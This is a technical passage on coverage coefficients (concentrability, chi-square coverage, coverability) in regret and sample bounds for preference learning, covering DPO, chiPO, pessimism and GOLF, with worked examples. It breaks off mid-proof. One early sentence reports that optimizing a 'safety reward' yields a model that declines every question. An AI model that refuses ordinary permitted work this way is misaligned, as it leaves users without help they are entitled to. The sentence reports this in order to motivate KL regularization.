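# Coverability and concentrability coefficients in regret bounds for online preference learning

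## Learning from comparisons, and what a regret bound promises

Online preference learning improves a language model using comparisons between its responses. The model writes two responses to a prompt, a person or another model picks the better one, and the training algorithm updates the model before it writes the next pair. A regret bound limits the learner's total shortfall relative to the best model it could have learned. Many of these bounds include a number that measures coverage, meaning how well a distribution of responses covers those that good models would give. Concentrability measures the coverage of a particular dataset, while coverability measures the best coverage any dataset could provide.

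### From comparisons to an objective

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives each prompt x a probability distribution over responses y. A language model is a policy that writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as a separate decision. For language models, one can equally treat the whole response as a single action, which makes the problem a contextual bandit, where each round consists of one prompt and one action. Training starts from a reference policy π_ref, usually a model that has just undergone supervised fine-tuning on example answers.

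To connect verdicts with quality, most of this theory assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response has a hidden reward r, and

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two options have equal rewards, each wins half the time. An option whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73.1% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95% of the time. Because only the difference matters, no number of comparisons can determine the absolute level of the rewards, but nothing below depends on that level. Assuming a single hidden reward does rule out cycles in which people on the whole prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, also analyze a general preference model without a hidden reward, where the target becomes the equilibrium of a game between two policies.

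Maximizing the reward alone would be a poor goal. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that the maximizer of a "safety reward" tends to decline every question, and that hard optimization exploits whatever errors a learned reward contains. The usual remedy is the KL-regularized objective

J_β(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref),

where KL(π‖π_ref), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the policies agree and grows as π drifts away. A small β lets the policy move far.

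This objective has an optimum that one can write down:

π*_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x), the average of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β·log(π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β·log Z(x). Put that into J_β and the reference policy cancels:

J_β(π) = E_x[β·log Z(x)] − β·KL(π‖π*_β).

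A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π*_β is the unique optimum. Its value is β·log Z(x) averaged over prompts, and any other policy's value is lower by exactly β times that policy's KL divergence from π*_β.

### One prompt, two responses

Suppose there is a single prompt with two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1. The reference policy produces B with probability π_ref(B) = 0.000001, and β = 0.05.

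The factor on B is exp(1/0.05) = exp(20), about 485 million, and multiplying it by B's reference probability of one in a million gives 485.2. Response A keeps its weight of 0.999999, so Z is about 486.2. The optimal policy therefore raises B's probability from one in a million to π*_β(B) = 485.2/486.2, or about 0.998. The optimal value is 0.05 × log(486.2), about 0.309. The reference policy has no penalty, but its expected reward is only a millionth of a point, so it falls short of the optimal value by about 0.309 in every round.

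| Policy | Probability of B | Expected reward | KL penalty | J_β | Loss per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.000001 | 0.309 |
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.311 | 0.189 | 0.120 |
| π*_β | 0.998 | 0.998 | 0.689 | 0.309 | 0 |
| Always B | 1 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.309 | 0.0001 |

The penalty cancels more than two thirds of B's value. Measured by reward alone, the gap between the reference policy and the optimum is 0.998.

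B beats A in 73.1% of comparisons, so a learner that knew to compare them would quickly find that B is better. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its expected value, the chance that B fails to win a majority of 44 such comparisons is less than 1%. A learner that samples both responses from the reference policy takes much longer, because it draws A twice in all but about two rounds in a million, and A against A is a coin toss whatever the rewards are. Xie and colleagues use a bandit of the same kind, with rewards of 1 and 1/2, in one of their proofs.

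The formula that expresses the reward through the optimal policy also has a practical use. In a comparison the term β·log Z(x) appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves the Bradley-Terry probability as a function of policies alone. Rafailov and colleagues built *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), or DPO, on this. With y₊ for the winner of a comparison and y₋ for the loser, DPO picks the policy π that minimizes the sum over all comparisons of

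−log σ( β·log[π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)] − β·log[π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)] ).

Earlier methods fitted a reward model and then ran reinforcement learning against it. DPO skips both steps, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits this with making training simpler and more stable. The theory uses the fact that every policy is also a reward model, whose reward is β·log(π/π_ref) up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the example, the DPO loss on a comparison of A with A equals log 2 for every policy where the loss is defined, so such comparisons, however many, do not move the algorithm away from the reference policy.

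### Where the comparisons come from

In the offline setting, the learner trains on a fixed set of comparisons collected before training starts. Annotators label pairs of responses, typically sampled from π_ref. In the online setting, the learner collects comparisons in rounds. In round t, it receives a prompt, chooses two responses, observes which one wins, adds the comparison to its data, and computes the next policy, π_{t+1}.

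The algorithm designer decides how the learner chooses responses. Online DPO samples both responses from the current policy, while the algorithm of Xie and colleagues takes one from the current policy and the other from π_ref. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies a version of the problem with numerical rewards in place of comparisons, and lets the choice depend on earlier feedback in any way. The offline setting is then the special case in which every response comes from π_ref. An online learner can therefore always imitate an offline one, and a guarantee for the better of the two strategies is never worse than the offline guarantee.

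Practice falls between fully offline and fully online learning. Xiong and colleagues describe companies that repeat the cycle about once a week, giving crowdworkers the newest model to collect new comparisons. Meta's LLaMA 2 project started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in its training data throughout. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) notes that most methods called "online" work this way, collecting a batch of comparisons after each update.

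The source of the data matters because an error that is small on one distribution can be enormous on another. Write μ for the distribution that produced the data and π for the policy of interest, and let e(y) be the error on response y. Then

E_π[e(y)] = E_μ[(π(y)/μ(y))·e(y)],

provided μ gives some probability to everything π can write. The factor π(y)/μ(y) is the density ratio. Where it is near 1, the error on the data is a fair guide to the error under π. Where it is huge, a mistake that hardly registers in the data counts in full under π, and where μ(y) is zero the data contain nothing about y at all.

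Suppose a reward model in the two-response example wrongly gives B a reward of 0. Its mean squared error is 0.998 under π*_β but only 0.000001 under π_ref, so a test set of ordinary size drawn from π_ref would not reveal the mistake.

Regret depends on errors of the second kind. Let π̂ be the policy that is optimal for an estimated reward r̂. Xiong and colleagues decompose its shortfall as

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) = E_{π*_β}[r − r̂] + E_{π̂}[r̂ − r] − β·KL(π*_β‖π̂).

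One expectation is over the best policy's responses and the other is over the learned policy's, but the fitting procedure controls the error only where it had comparisons. With the mistaken reward model above, π̂ equals π_ref. The first term is then 0.998, the second is nearly zero, and the third subtracts 0.689, which gives the 0.309 in the table. The second term accounts for a familiar failure of language-model training, in which a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses tracks true quality early on but diverges from it as optimization changes the policy's responses.

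### Regret, sample complexity and the size of the class

The regret after T rounds is

Reg(T) = Σ_{t=1}^{T} [J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π_t)].

Each round has two responses, but Wang and colleagues count regret only for the policy that produces the first. The learner can therefore use the second to gather information without adding to its regret. In the example, a learner that always uses the reference policy has a regret of 0.309·T, which grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. A useful bound grows more slowly than T, so the average regret per round goes to zero.

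Choosing the best fit to past data is not enough to achieve this. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives a small counterexample with ordinary rewards. One decision always pays 1/2, and another pays 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise nothing. A greedy learner tries each once and then always plays the one with the better average so far. With probability 1/4, the second decision pays nothing on its only trial, so the learner never returns to it and loses an average of 1/4 per round from then on. The greedy rule fails because feedback is partial, meaning that the learner sees only the payoff of the decision it plays. The same rule would work if both payoffs were visible in every round.

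Sample complexity asks a different question: how many comparisons does it take to end up with a policy within ε of the optimum? A regret bound answers it almost for free. J_β is concave in the policy, so the mixture that averages π_1, …, π_T does at least as well as those policies do on average, and its shortfall is at most Reg(T)/T. Xie and colleagues instead return the best policy of the run, which also cannot be worse than the average. If Reg(T) is at most √(C·T·log|Π|) for some coefficient C, the average shortfall is at most √(C·log|Π|/T), and this drops to ε once

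T = C·log|Π|/ε².

The guarantee of Xie and colleagues has this form with coverability as C, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors for the range of the rewards. Halving ε quadruples the number of samples needed, and doubling C doubles it. A bound on regret implies a bound on sample complexity, but the reverse does not hold. A learner may write a thousand bad responses to gather information and finish with an excellent policy, so it can have good sample complexity and still have large regret.

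Π in these formulas is the policy class, the set of policies from which the learner picks; for a neural network, one policy for each setting of the weights. The bounds assume realizability, which here means that π*_β belongs to Π. The logarithm comes from a counting argument. Fix one member of the class, with losses between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, its average loss on n independent examples strays from the true mean by more than ε with probability at most 2·exp(−2nε²). But the learner chooses after seeing the data, so the estimate has to hold for every member at once, and the chance that at least one fails is up to |Π| times larger. Keeping that chance below δ takes

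n = log(2|Π|/δ)/(2ε²)

examples. The number of possible prompts and responses does not enter. A model with d weights of 16 bits each has at most 2^(16d) settings, so log|Π| is at most a little over 11d, large but proportional to the size of the model. For infinite classes, other measures of capacity take its place.

That argument draws the training examples and the test from the same distribution. The log|Π| term is therefore present even when the learner trains on data from the test distribution, and C accounts for the added difficulty of learning from data drawn from a different one.

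A regret bound of this kind guarantees that, for every reward function the assumptions allow, regret stays below the stated amount with probability at least 1 − δ. Actual regret may be far lower, and a coefficient in the bound may reflect a real obstacle to learning or only the method of proof. Showing that the obstacle is real requires a lower bound, which is a proof that every algorithm (or every algorithm of some type) must incur at least a certain amount of regret on some problem.

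A coverage coefficient is easy to justify when the dataset is fixed, because if nobody sampled response B, no method can learn its reward from the data. It is less clear why a regret bound should depend on coverage when the learner picks its own data. An online learner can generate B itself, and 44 comparisons would then leave little doubt about B's reward. But it has to find B first, and with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens. Foster and colleagues count the feedback a learner requests separately from the samples it draws from the model, and a learner can need little of one and a huge amount of the other. A coverage coefficient in an online bound might therefore reflect the comparisons needed, the computation needed, or a constant that a sharper proof would shrink.

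## Concentrability and chi-square coverage of a fixed dataset

Coverage coefficients come from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner must find a good policy from records of another policy's decisions. A robot's logs, for instance, list its states, its actions, the resulting rewards and the states that followed. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, analyze fitted Q-iteration, a standard method that estimates the total future reward of taking each action in each state. The learner starts with an arbitrary guess at these values. It then fits a function to predict, for every recorded step, the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action under the current guess. The fitted function becomes the new guess. After many repetitions, the learner adopts the policy that takes the highest-valued action in every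 state.

The fitted model is accurate on average over the states and actions in the dataset. The new policy may visit others, so any guarantee needs a limit on how far the policy's distribution over states and actions can differ from the dataset's.

### The largest density ratio

Chen and Jiang's limit is a number C such that

ν(s,a)/μ(s,a) ≤ C

for every state s and action a. Here μ is the distribution of the data, and ν is any distribution that some policy could produce after some number of steps. They credit the original definition to Munos (2003), and they list Munos and Szepesvári (2008) among the earlier analyses of such methods on finite datasets. If the class F of candidate value functions is also rich enough for the repeated fitting, the learner gets within ε of the optimum (as a fraction of the largest possible return) with about

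C·log|F| / (ε²(1−γ)⁴)

recorded steps, where γ is the factor by which the learner discounts each further step into the future. C multiplies the amount of data, just as it does in the formula C·log|Π|/ε². Chen and Jiang also proved that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If nothing restricts how the environment moves from state to state, even the most favorable data distribution leaves problems that no algorithm can solve with a polynomial number of samples.

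Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define concentrability for a chosen policy class Π, and take the largest ratio over all its policies and all time steps. When a whole response counts as one action there are no later steps, and the definition becomes

C_conc(μ) = max over π in Π, x and y of π(y|x)/μ(y|x).

Theorists call this L-infinity concentrability, after the mathematical notation for a maximum. It gives a simple guarantee. Replacing every density ratio with the largest one can only raise an average, so for any error e and any policy π in the class,

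E_π[e(y)²] ≤ C_conc(μ)·E_μ[e(y)²].

### Covering only the best policy

Requiring the data to cover every policy in the class is a strong condition. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) gives an example with two actions, where the data contain plenty of the good one. Finding a good policy should be easy, yet C_conc is huge if the class includes a policy that picks the bad action.

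If the rewards in the two-response example are swapped, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0, so always writing A is optimal. The reference policy writes A 999,999 times in a million, so the optimal policy has a largest density ratio of 1.000001. But a class that includes "always B" has a concentrability of one million because of that policy, even though its reward is 0.

Still, an ordinary learner can end up with that policy. Suppose the data contain a single comparison of B with A. B wins it with probability 26.9%, and if it does, the best-fitting reward function ranks B first. A learner that maximizes estimated reward without accounting for uncertainty will then switch to B.

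In the decomposition of Xiong and colleagues, the term E_{π̂}[r̂ − r] is difficult to control. The learned policy π̂ favors responses with high estimated rewards, so it tends to favor those that r̂ overrates, which makes the term large. Nobody knows before training which responses these will be, so the usual way to control the term is to require the dataset to cover every policy the learner might choose.

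A pessimistic learner lowers each estimate by a margin, which is wide where the data are thin, so that with high probability r̂(y) ≤ r(y) for every response. Then E_{π̂}[r̂ − r] cannot be positive. Dropping it and the KL term leaves

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_{π*_β}[r − r̂].

Only the optimal policy's responses appear on the right, so only they need coverage. The relevant number is now single-policy concentrability, which for data sampled from π_ref is

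C*_ref = max over x and y of π*_β(y|x)/π_ref(y|x).

This is typically much smaller than a coefficient for all policies, as *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) notes. In the swapped example, the pessimistic learner lowers its score for B because B appears only once in the data, and it keeps writing A.

### From the largest ratio to an average

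Even for a single policy, the largest ratio can overstate the difficulty, since it may belong to a response that the policy almost never writes. A finer measure comes from rewriting the mean error under π as an average over the data. With w(y) = π(y)/μ(y),

E_π[|e|] = E_μ[w·|e|] ≤ √(E_μ[w²]) · √(E_μ[e²]).

The inequality is Cauchy-Schwarz, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. One of the two factors in w² turns the average under μ back into an average under π, so E_μ[w²] = E_π[w], and

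E_π[|e|] ≤ √( C_χ(π)·E_μ[e²] ), where C_χ(π) = E_π[π(y)/μ(y)].

The chi-square coverage of π is C_χ(π) = E_μ[w²], also averaged over prompts when there are several. It is named after the chi-square divergence, E_μ[(w − 1)²], which expands to E_μ[w²] − 2·E_μ[w] + 1. Since E_μ[w] = 1, the coverage is one plus the divergence, and it equals 1 when π and μ agree. The coverage is also the average of the density ratio w under π, so it never exceeds the largest density ratio.

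How much smaller it is depends on how often π writes the responses with the large ratios. The original two-response example, in which B is worth 1 and π_ref writes it once in a million, gives very different answers as β changes:

| β | Probability of B under π*_β | C*_ref | Chi-square coverage of π*_β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.998 | 998,000 | 996,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.022 | 21,600 | 465 |
| 0.2 | 0.00015 | 148 | 1.02 |

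At β = 0.2, the optimal policy produces B 148 times as often as the reference policy does, but still only about 15 times in 100,000, so B barely affects the average density ratio. At β = 0.05, the optimal policy produces B 99.8% of the time and B's ratio is 998,000, so the average is about 0.998 × 998,000, or 996,000, which is almost as large as B's ratio.

The Cauchy-Schwarz step is also tight here. For the reward model that wrongly gives B a reward of 0, the bound is √(996,000 × 0.000001), or 0.998, which is exactly the model's mean error under π*_β. The coefficient is large because the data are short of useful comparisons. Only about two pairs in a million compare A with B, so collecting 44 such comparisons takes about 22 million pairs.

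### Offline learning from comparisons

Comparisons give information only about differences in reward, so the derivation uses the error on a difference, e(y) − e(y′), instead of the error on one response. In the data, both responses come from π_ref. To evaluate π, we draw y from π and y′ from π_ref. The probability of y′ is then the same in both cases and cancels from the density ratio, which leaves π(y)/π_ref(y) as before. Comparisons therefore need the same chi-square coverage as numerical rewards, although each comparison carries less information.

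In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) assumed that the reward is a linear function of d known features of the prompt and response, and fitted it by maximum likelihood under the Bradley-Terry model. With n comparisons, the error of the fit shrinks like √(d/n) when measured by the feature differences that occur in the data. That measure gives little weight to directions the comparisons rarely test, so choosing the response with the highest estimated reward, without pessimism, can fail. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases in which this policy falls short by at least 0.1 on average, however large n is. Under the same coverage assumption, a pessimistic version has a shortfall of order √(d/n).

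A language model's reward is unlikely to be linear in features fixed beforehand. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) allows any class of reward functions, including rewards that depend on a whole trajectory (the full sequence of states and actions, such as a complete response). Its learner first keeps every reward function whose likelihood on the data is close to the highest. It then subtracts the average reward of a reference distribution from each policy's expected reward, so that an arbitrary constant added to the rewards does not affect the result. Finally, it picks the policy for which this difference is largest in the worst case over the reward functions it kept.

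Zhan and colleagues' coverage coefficient measures how much a candidate reward function's errors can grow, in the worst case, between the data and the target policy. It is at most the density ratio for whole trajectories, and it can be smaller when the reward class is simple enough that comparing some responses determines the rewards of others. They also proved lower bounds that separate this problem from ordinary offline reinforcement learning. Covering individual steps can be enough when the learner sees a reward at every step, but feedback on whole trajectories requires coverage of whole trajectories.

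Finding the policy with the best worst case is also computationally hard in general, and Zhan and colleagues suggest a relaxed version for practical use. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Kang and Oh, 2025) avoids the explicit set of reward functions by training a policy and a model against each other, and still obtains a bound on the number of comparisons under trajectory concentrability. The difficulty of computing a pessimistic policy is therefore at least partly separate from the need for coverage.

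### Why a KL penalty is too weak

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) found, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, that a KL penalty for leaving π_ref provides too little pessimism when the aim is high reward. Most language-model training already includes such a penalty. Zhu and colleagues had suggested that it might supply the needed pessimism, pointing to the regularization that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human comparisons.

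The reason is that, in the change-of-measure bound, the possible error in a policy's estimated reward grows with the square root of its chi-square coverage, while the KL divergence averages only the logarithm of the density ratio. For the policy that always writes B, the ratio is one million. The error can therefore be 1,000 times the error on the data (the square root), while the penalty is proportional to only 13.8 (the logarithm).

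Huang and colleagues penalize the chi-square coverage itself. Let s be the mean squared error on the data, and let λ be the weight of the penalty. With rewards measured relative to the average under π_ref, the change of measure gives

E_π[r] ≥ E_π[r̂] − √(C_χ(π)·s) ≥ E_π[r̂] − λ·C_χ(π) − s/(4λ).

The last step uses the fact that √(ab) is at most the average of a and b. A learner that maximizes E_π[r̂] − λ·C_χ(π) is therefore maximizing a lower bound on the true reward, apart from a term that is the same for every policy. Its shortfall against any policy π is at most

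√(C_χ(π)·s) + λ·C_χ(π) + s/(4λ),

and the best λ brings this down to 2√(C_χ(π)·s). The coverage of the learned policy has dropped out. Since s is of order log|Π|/n, the learner needs about C_χ(π)·log|Π|/ε² comparisons to do nearly as well as π, with further factors for the range of the rewards. The best λ depends on C_χ(π), which the learner doesn't know. Setting λ without that knowledge makes the bound on the shortfall grow with C_χ(π) instead of its square root.

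Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) needs no separate reward model. It replaces log z in the DPO loss with z + log z, where z is π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), and clips extreme values. The added z produces the chi-square penalty. The logarithm is retained because it keeps every probability above zero, which is necessary to express rewards in terms of policies.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with one prompt, four responses and n comparisons. The reference policy produces a₀ half of the time, a₁ and a₂ with probability 1/(2n) each, and a₃ otherwise. The learner considers two reward functions, which both give 1/2 to a₀ and 0 to a₃. One gives 1 to a₁ and 0 to a₂, and the other does the reverse. For large n, the data contain neither a₁ nor a₂ with probability about 13.5%, in which case both functions fit equally well.

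Suppose a₁ is the good response but the learner selects the reward function that favors a₂. With n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, DPO's policy outputs a₂, which has zero reward, about 96% of the time, and its average reward is 0.02. Always outputting a₀, which makes up half the data, would give an average reward of 0.5. With the same reward function and a weight of 0.05, χPO outputs a₀ more than 99% of the time and a₂ about 0.5% of the time.

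The example depends on the tie going the wrong way. If a coin toss settled it, DPO would do very well half the time and very badly the other half, matching a₀ on average. The example therefore shows a risk more than an average loss, and a high-probability guarantee has to exclude that risk. Raising β well above 1/(2·log n), which is about 0.072 here, removes the risk, but such a strong penalty also limits how much the policy can improve where the data are good. Huang and colleagues added a second prompt and proved that, whatever the value of β, DPO falls short by at least the order of 1/log n with some constant probability. χPO's shortfall on the same problem is of order 1/√n.

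They also trained a one-billion-parameter model on a summarization dataset and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against a baseline. At β = 0.05, after one pass through the data, χPO won 56.5% of the time and DPO 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, χPO won 48.0% and DPO 38.0%. With β = 0.005 and four passes, χPO won 51.6% and DPO 0.5%. The comparison was a little uneven because the researchers tuned two extra parameters for χPO, but this is unlikely to explain a 51-point gap.

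The guarantee relies on a hidden reward. Under general preferences, where the target is a policy that no other policy beats on average, Huang and colleagues proved that covering the target alone is not enough. The learner also needs data about rival policies to know that none of them beats the target. They built two problems in which the target's density ratio is at most 2 everywhere, but any algorithm errs by at least 1/8 on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

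### When the KL penalty is part of the goal

χPO's guarantee concerns reward alone. If the goal is J_β, with its KL penalty included, errors in the reward estimate matter less. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, start from the bound

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂) ≤ (1/β)·E_{π_mid}[(r − r̂)²],

where π_mid is the optimal policy for some reward function between r and r̂. The error now enters squared. The mean squared error shrinks like 1/n, so the shortfall does too, and the number of samples grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

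The difficulty is that nobody knows π_mid, and earlier proofs of the 1/ε rate required coverage of all policies to deal with it. Zhao and colleagues remove it with pessimism. If r̂ is below r everywhere, moving from the true reward towards the estimate takes probability away from the responses that r̂ underrates most. The mean squared error is then largest under π*_β itself, and covering π*_β is enough. Leaving out logarithmic factors, their learner needs about

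D*·log|R| / (β·ε)

samples, where R is the class of reward functions and D* is a coverage coefficient for π*_β. To compute D*, take each response and find the two candidate reward functions that disagree most about it relative to their mean squared disagreement on the data. The squared ratio is that response's coefficient, and D* averages these coefficients under π*_β.

D* can be smaller or larger than C*_ref. One of the paper's examples has three actions, and the third action's reward is always the sum of the other two. Data on the first two actions determine the third's reward, so D* stays below a constant even when the third action is so rare in the data that C*_ref is enormous. In the two-response example, the rewards are unrelated, so data on one response don't help estimate the other's reward. With numerical rewards, D* in that example is about 998,000, the same as C*_ref.

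Zhao and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For small ε, there are problems on which every offline algorithm needs on the order of C*_ref·log|R|/(β·ε) samples, so no algorithm can reduce the coefficient's effect to a separate additive term that does not grow as ε shrinks. They extended both results to comparisons, using a coverage coefficient adapted to reward differences. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) also obtains the 1/ε rate with single-policy coverage when the penalty is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped.

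Zhao and colleagues proved that if the penalty in the objective is a chi-square divergence, the number of samples needed depends on ε, the strength of the penalty and the size of the reward class, but not on a coverage coefficient. The learner doesn't need pessimism either. In their simulations with 100 actions, reference policies with different coverage led to persistently different shortfalls under the KL penalty, but to nearly equal ones under the chi-square penalty once there were many samples. This is because a chi-square penalty keeps the optimal policy close to the data. In the two-response example, with a penalty of half the chi-square divergence and a weight of 0.05, the optimal policy produces B 21 times in a million, compared with 99.8% of the time under the KL penalty.

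## Coverability, the best coverage any data distribution could give

An online learner has no fixed dataset, so it is unclear what belongs in the denominator of the density ratio. After one round the learner's own data may contain a single response, and the ratio for every other response is infinite. In *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, Xie and colleagues used the best distribution that anyone could have chosen. For a single prompt, their coverability coefficient is

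C_cov = min over μ of C_conc(μ) = min over μ of [ max over π in Π and y of π(y)/μ(y) ].

Here μ ranges over all distributions, including ones that someone could design only with full knowledge of the environment. The learner never receives data from the best μ and does not need to know it. The coefficient depends only on the policy class and the environment.

### Adding up the highest probabilities

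The minimum over all distributions looks hard to compute, but it has a simple formula. Let m(y) be the highest probability that any policy in the class gives to response y. Then

C_cov = Σ_y m(y).

Xie and colleagues call this sum the cumulative reachability. The proof has two halves. First, take any distribution μ and write C for its concentrability. By definition m(y) ≤ C·μ(y) for every y, and since the probabilities μ(y) add up to one, summing over y gives Σ_y m(y) ≤ C. So no distribution has a concentrability below the sum. Second, let μ* give each response a probability proportional to m(y), which means μ*(y) = m(y)/Σm. For any policy in the class,

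π(y)/μ*(y) = (π(y)/m(y))·Σm ≤ Σm,

because π(y) is at most m(y). So μ* achieves the sum, and the two quantities are equal.

Take four responses and a class of three policies, which give them probabilities (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). The highest probabilities are 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.1, so C_cov is 2.2. Some other distributions come close:

| Data distribution | Probabilities | Concentrability |
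|---|---|---|
| First policy alone | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 7 |
| Uniform | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2.8 |
| Equal mixture of the three policies | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.33 |
| μ* | 0.318, 0.318, 0.318, 0.045 | 2.2 |

The uniform distribution wastes samples on the fourth response, which no policy favors. Every mixture of the three policies produces the fourth response 10% of the time, so none matches μ* exactly, but the equal mixture is nearly as good.

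The sum measures how much the policies differ. It is 1 if they are all the same, and it equals the number of policies if no two of them can produce the same response. It cannot exceed the number of policies or the number of responses.

In the two-response example with β = 0.05, consider the class containing only π_ref and π*_β. The highest probability of A is 0.999999 and the highest probability of B is 0.998, so C_cov is about 2. An even split between A and B covers both policies about equally well. Data from π_ref have a concentrability of 998,000 for the same class, about 500,000 times the coverability.

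Coverability can be larger than the best policy's density ratio to the reference policy. Suppose there are a thousand responses, and for each one the class has a policy that always writes it. Then C_cov is 1,000. If the reference policy writes the best response half the time, the best policy's density ratio is only 2, and the regret bound of a pessimistic offline learner depends on that ratio instead of C_cov. An online learner would do better to use the offline learner's approach in this case.

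### Several steps, and things the learner cannot influence

When a problem has H steps, the definition uses the probability that a policy reaches state s and takes action a at step h. The sum for each step runs over pairs of states and actions, and C_cov is the largest of the H sums. C_cov is at most the number of states times the number of actions. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that one can also define coverability over states alone, which changes the coefficient by at most a factor of the number of actions.

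The bound in terms of states can be very loose. Suppose a video game has 50 underlying situations and 4 buttons, and each situation appears on the screen as one of its own million images, chosen at random. A learner that sees only the screen has to deal with 50 million states. The highest probability of reaching any one image is a millionth of the highest probability of reaching its situation, so summing over a situation's images gives the highest probability of reaching that situation. C_cov is therefore still at most 50 × 4, or 200.

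Xie and colleagues prove this in general, and also for background events that the learner cannot affect, such as a television playing in a robot's room. A policy may react to the television, but it cannot change what is on. The best way to reach a given position while a given picture is showing is to make the position as likely as possible, and the probabilities of the pictures add up to one.

In language-model training, the prompt is a background event of this kind. With several prompts, C_cov is the average over prompts of the sum over responses, and it does not depend on the number of prompts.

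Treating each token as a step doesn't change the coefficient either. The state is then everything written so far, so at the last token the state and action together are the whole response. Per-step coverability therefore equals trajectory-level coverability, the version over whole responses that Xie and colleagues use in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*. In other settings the two can differ greatly. If a learner presses one of two buttons 20 times and its only state is the number of presses so far, coverability is 2 per step but about a million over trajectories. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms for online preference learning with general function classes have guarantees that depend on the trajectory version.

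### An algorithm that pays only for coverability

A learner that could sample from μ* could run an offline method such as fitted Q-iteration on the samples. The online learner can't sample from μ*, but Xie and colleagues showed that an existing algorithm, GOLF ("Global Optimism based on Local Fitting"), succeeds without trying to find μ*. GOLF was introduced in *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021).

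GOLF works with a class F of candidate value functions. Each candidate f assigns to every step h, state s and action a an estimate f_h(s,a) of the reward still to come. In each round, the algorithm does three things:

1. It keeps the candidates that fit all past data nearly as well as possible.
2. From these it picks the candidate that promises the highest total reward from the starting state.
3. It plays that candidate's greedy policy, which always takes the action with the highest estimate, for one episode of H steps and records what happens.

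GOLF tests the fit at step h by comparing f_h(s,a) with the target r + max over a′ of f_{h+1}(s′,a′), where r is the observed reward and s′ is the observed next state, and summing the squared differences over the past data. Rewards and next states vary at random, so even a correct candidate leaves some squared difference. GOLF therefore subtracts the smallest total that any function in the class achieves against the same targets. It keeps f if the excess is at most b at every step, where b is of order log(TH|F|/δ) and δ is the allowed chance of failure.

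Any candidate's estimates for step h+1 imply values for step h, namely the immediate reward plus the expected value of the best next action. The analysis assumes completeness, meaning that the class contains the function these values define, whichever candidate we start from. Under this assumption, the subtraction removes only the noise, and the excess measures how inconsistent f is from one step to the next. This inconsistency, f_h(s,a) minus the value computed from f_{h+1}, is the Bellman error. When a whole response is a single action, there is no next step, so the Bellman error is the error in the estimated reward, and completeness requires only that the class contain the true reward function.

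With rewards that add up to at most 1 per episode, and regret measured in reward alone, GOLF satisfies

Reg(T) ≤ O( H·√(C_cov·T·log(TH|F|/δ)·log T) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Up to logarithms this is H·√(C_cov·T·log|F|), so H²·C_cov·log|F|/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the optimum.

### How the proof works

The proof is easiest to follow for a single prompt and a single step. Here r is the true reward, r̂_t is the candidate that GOLF picks in round t, and e_t(y) = r̂_t(y) − r(y) is its error, which is at most 1 in absolute value.

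The argument starts from optimism. With high probability the true reward function always passes the test of fit, so it is among the candidates in every round. GOLF picks the candidate with the highest promise, and that promise is at least the true value of the best policy. Hence

J(π*) − J(π_t) ≤ E_{π_t}[r̂_t] − E_{π_t}[r] = E_{π_t}[e_t],

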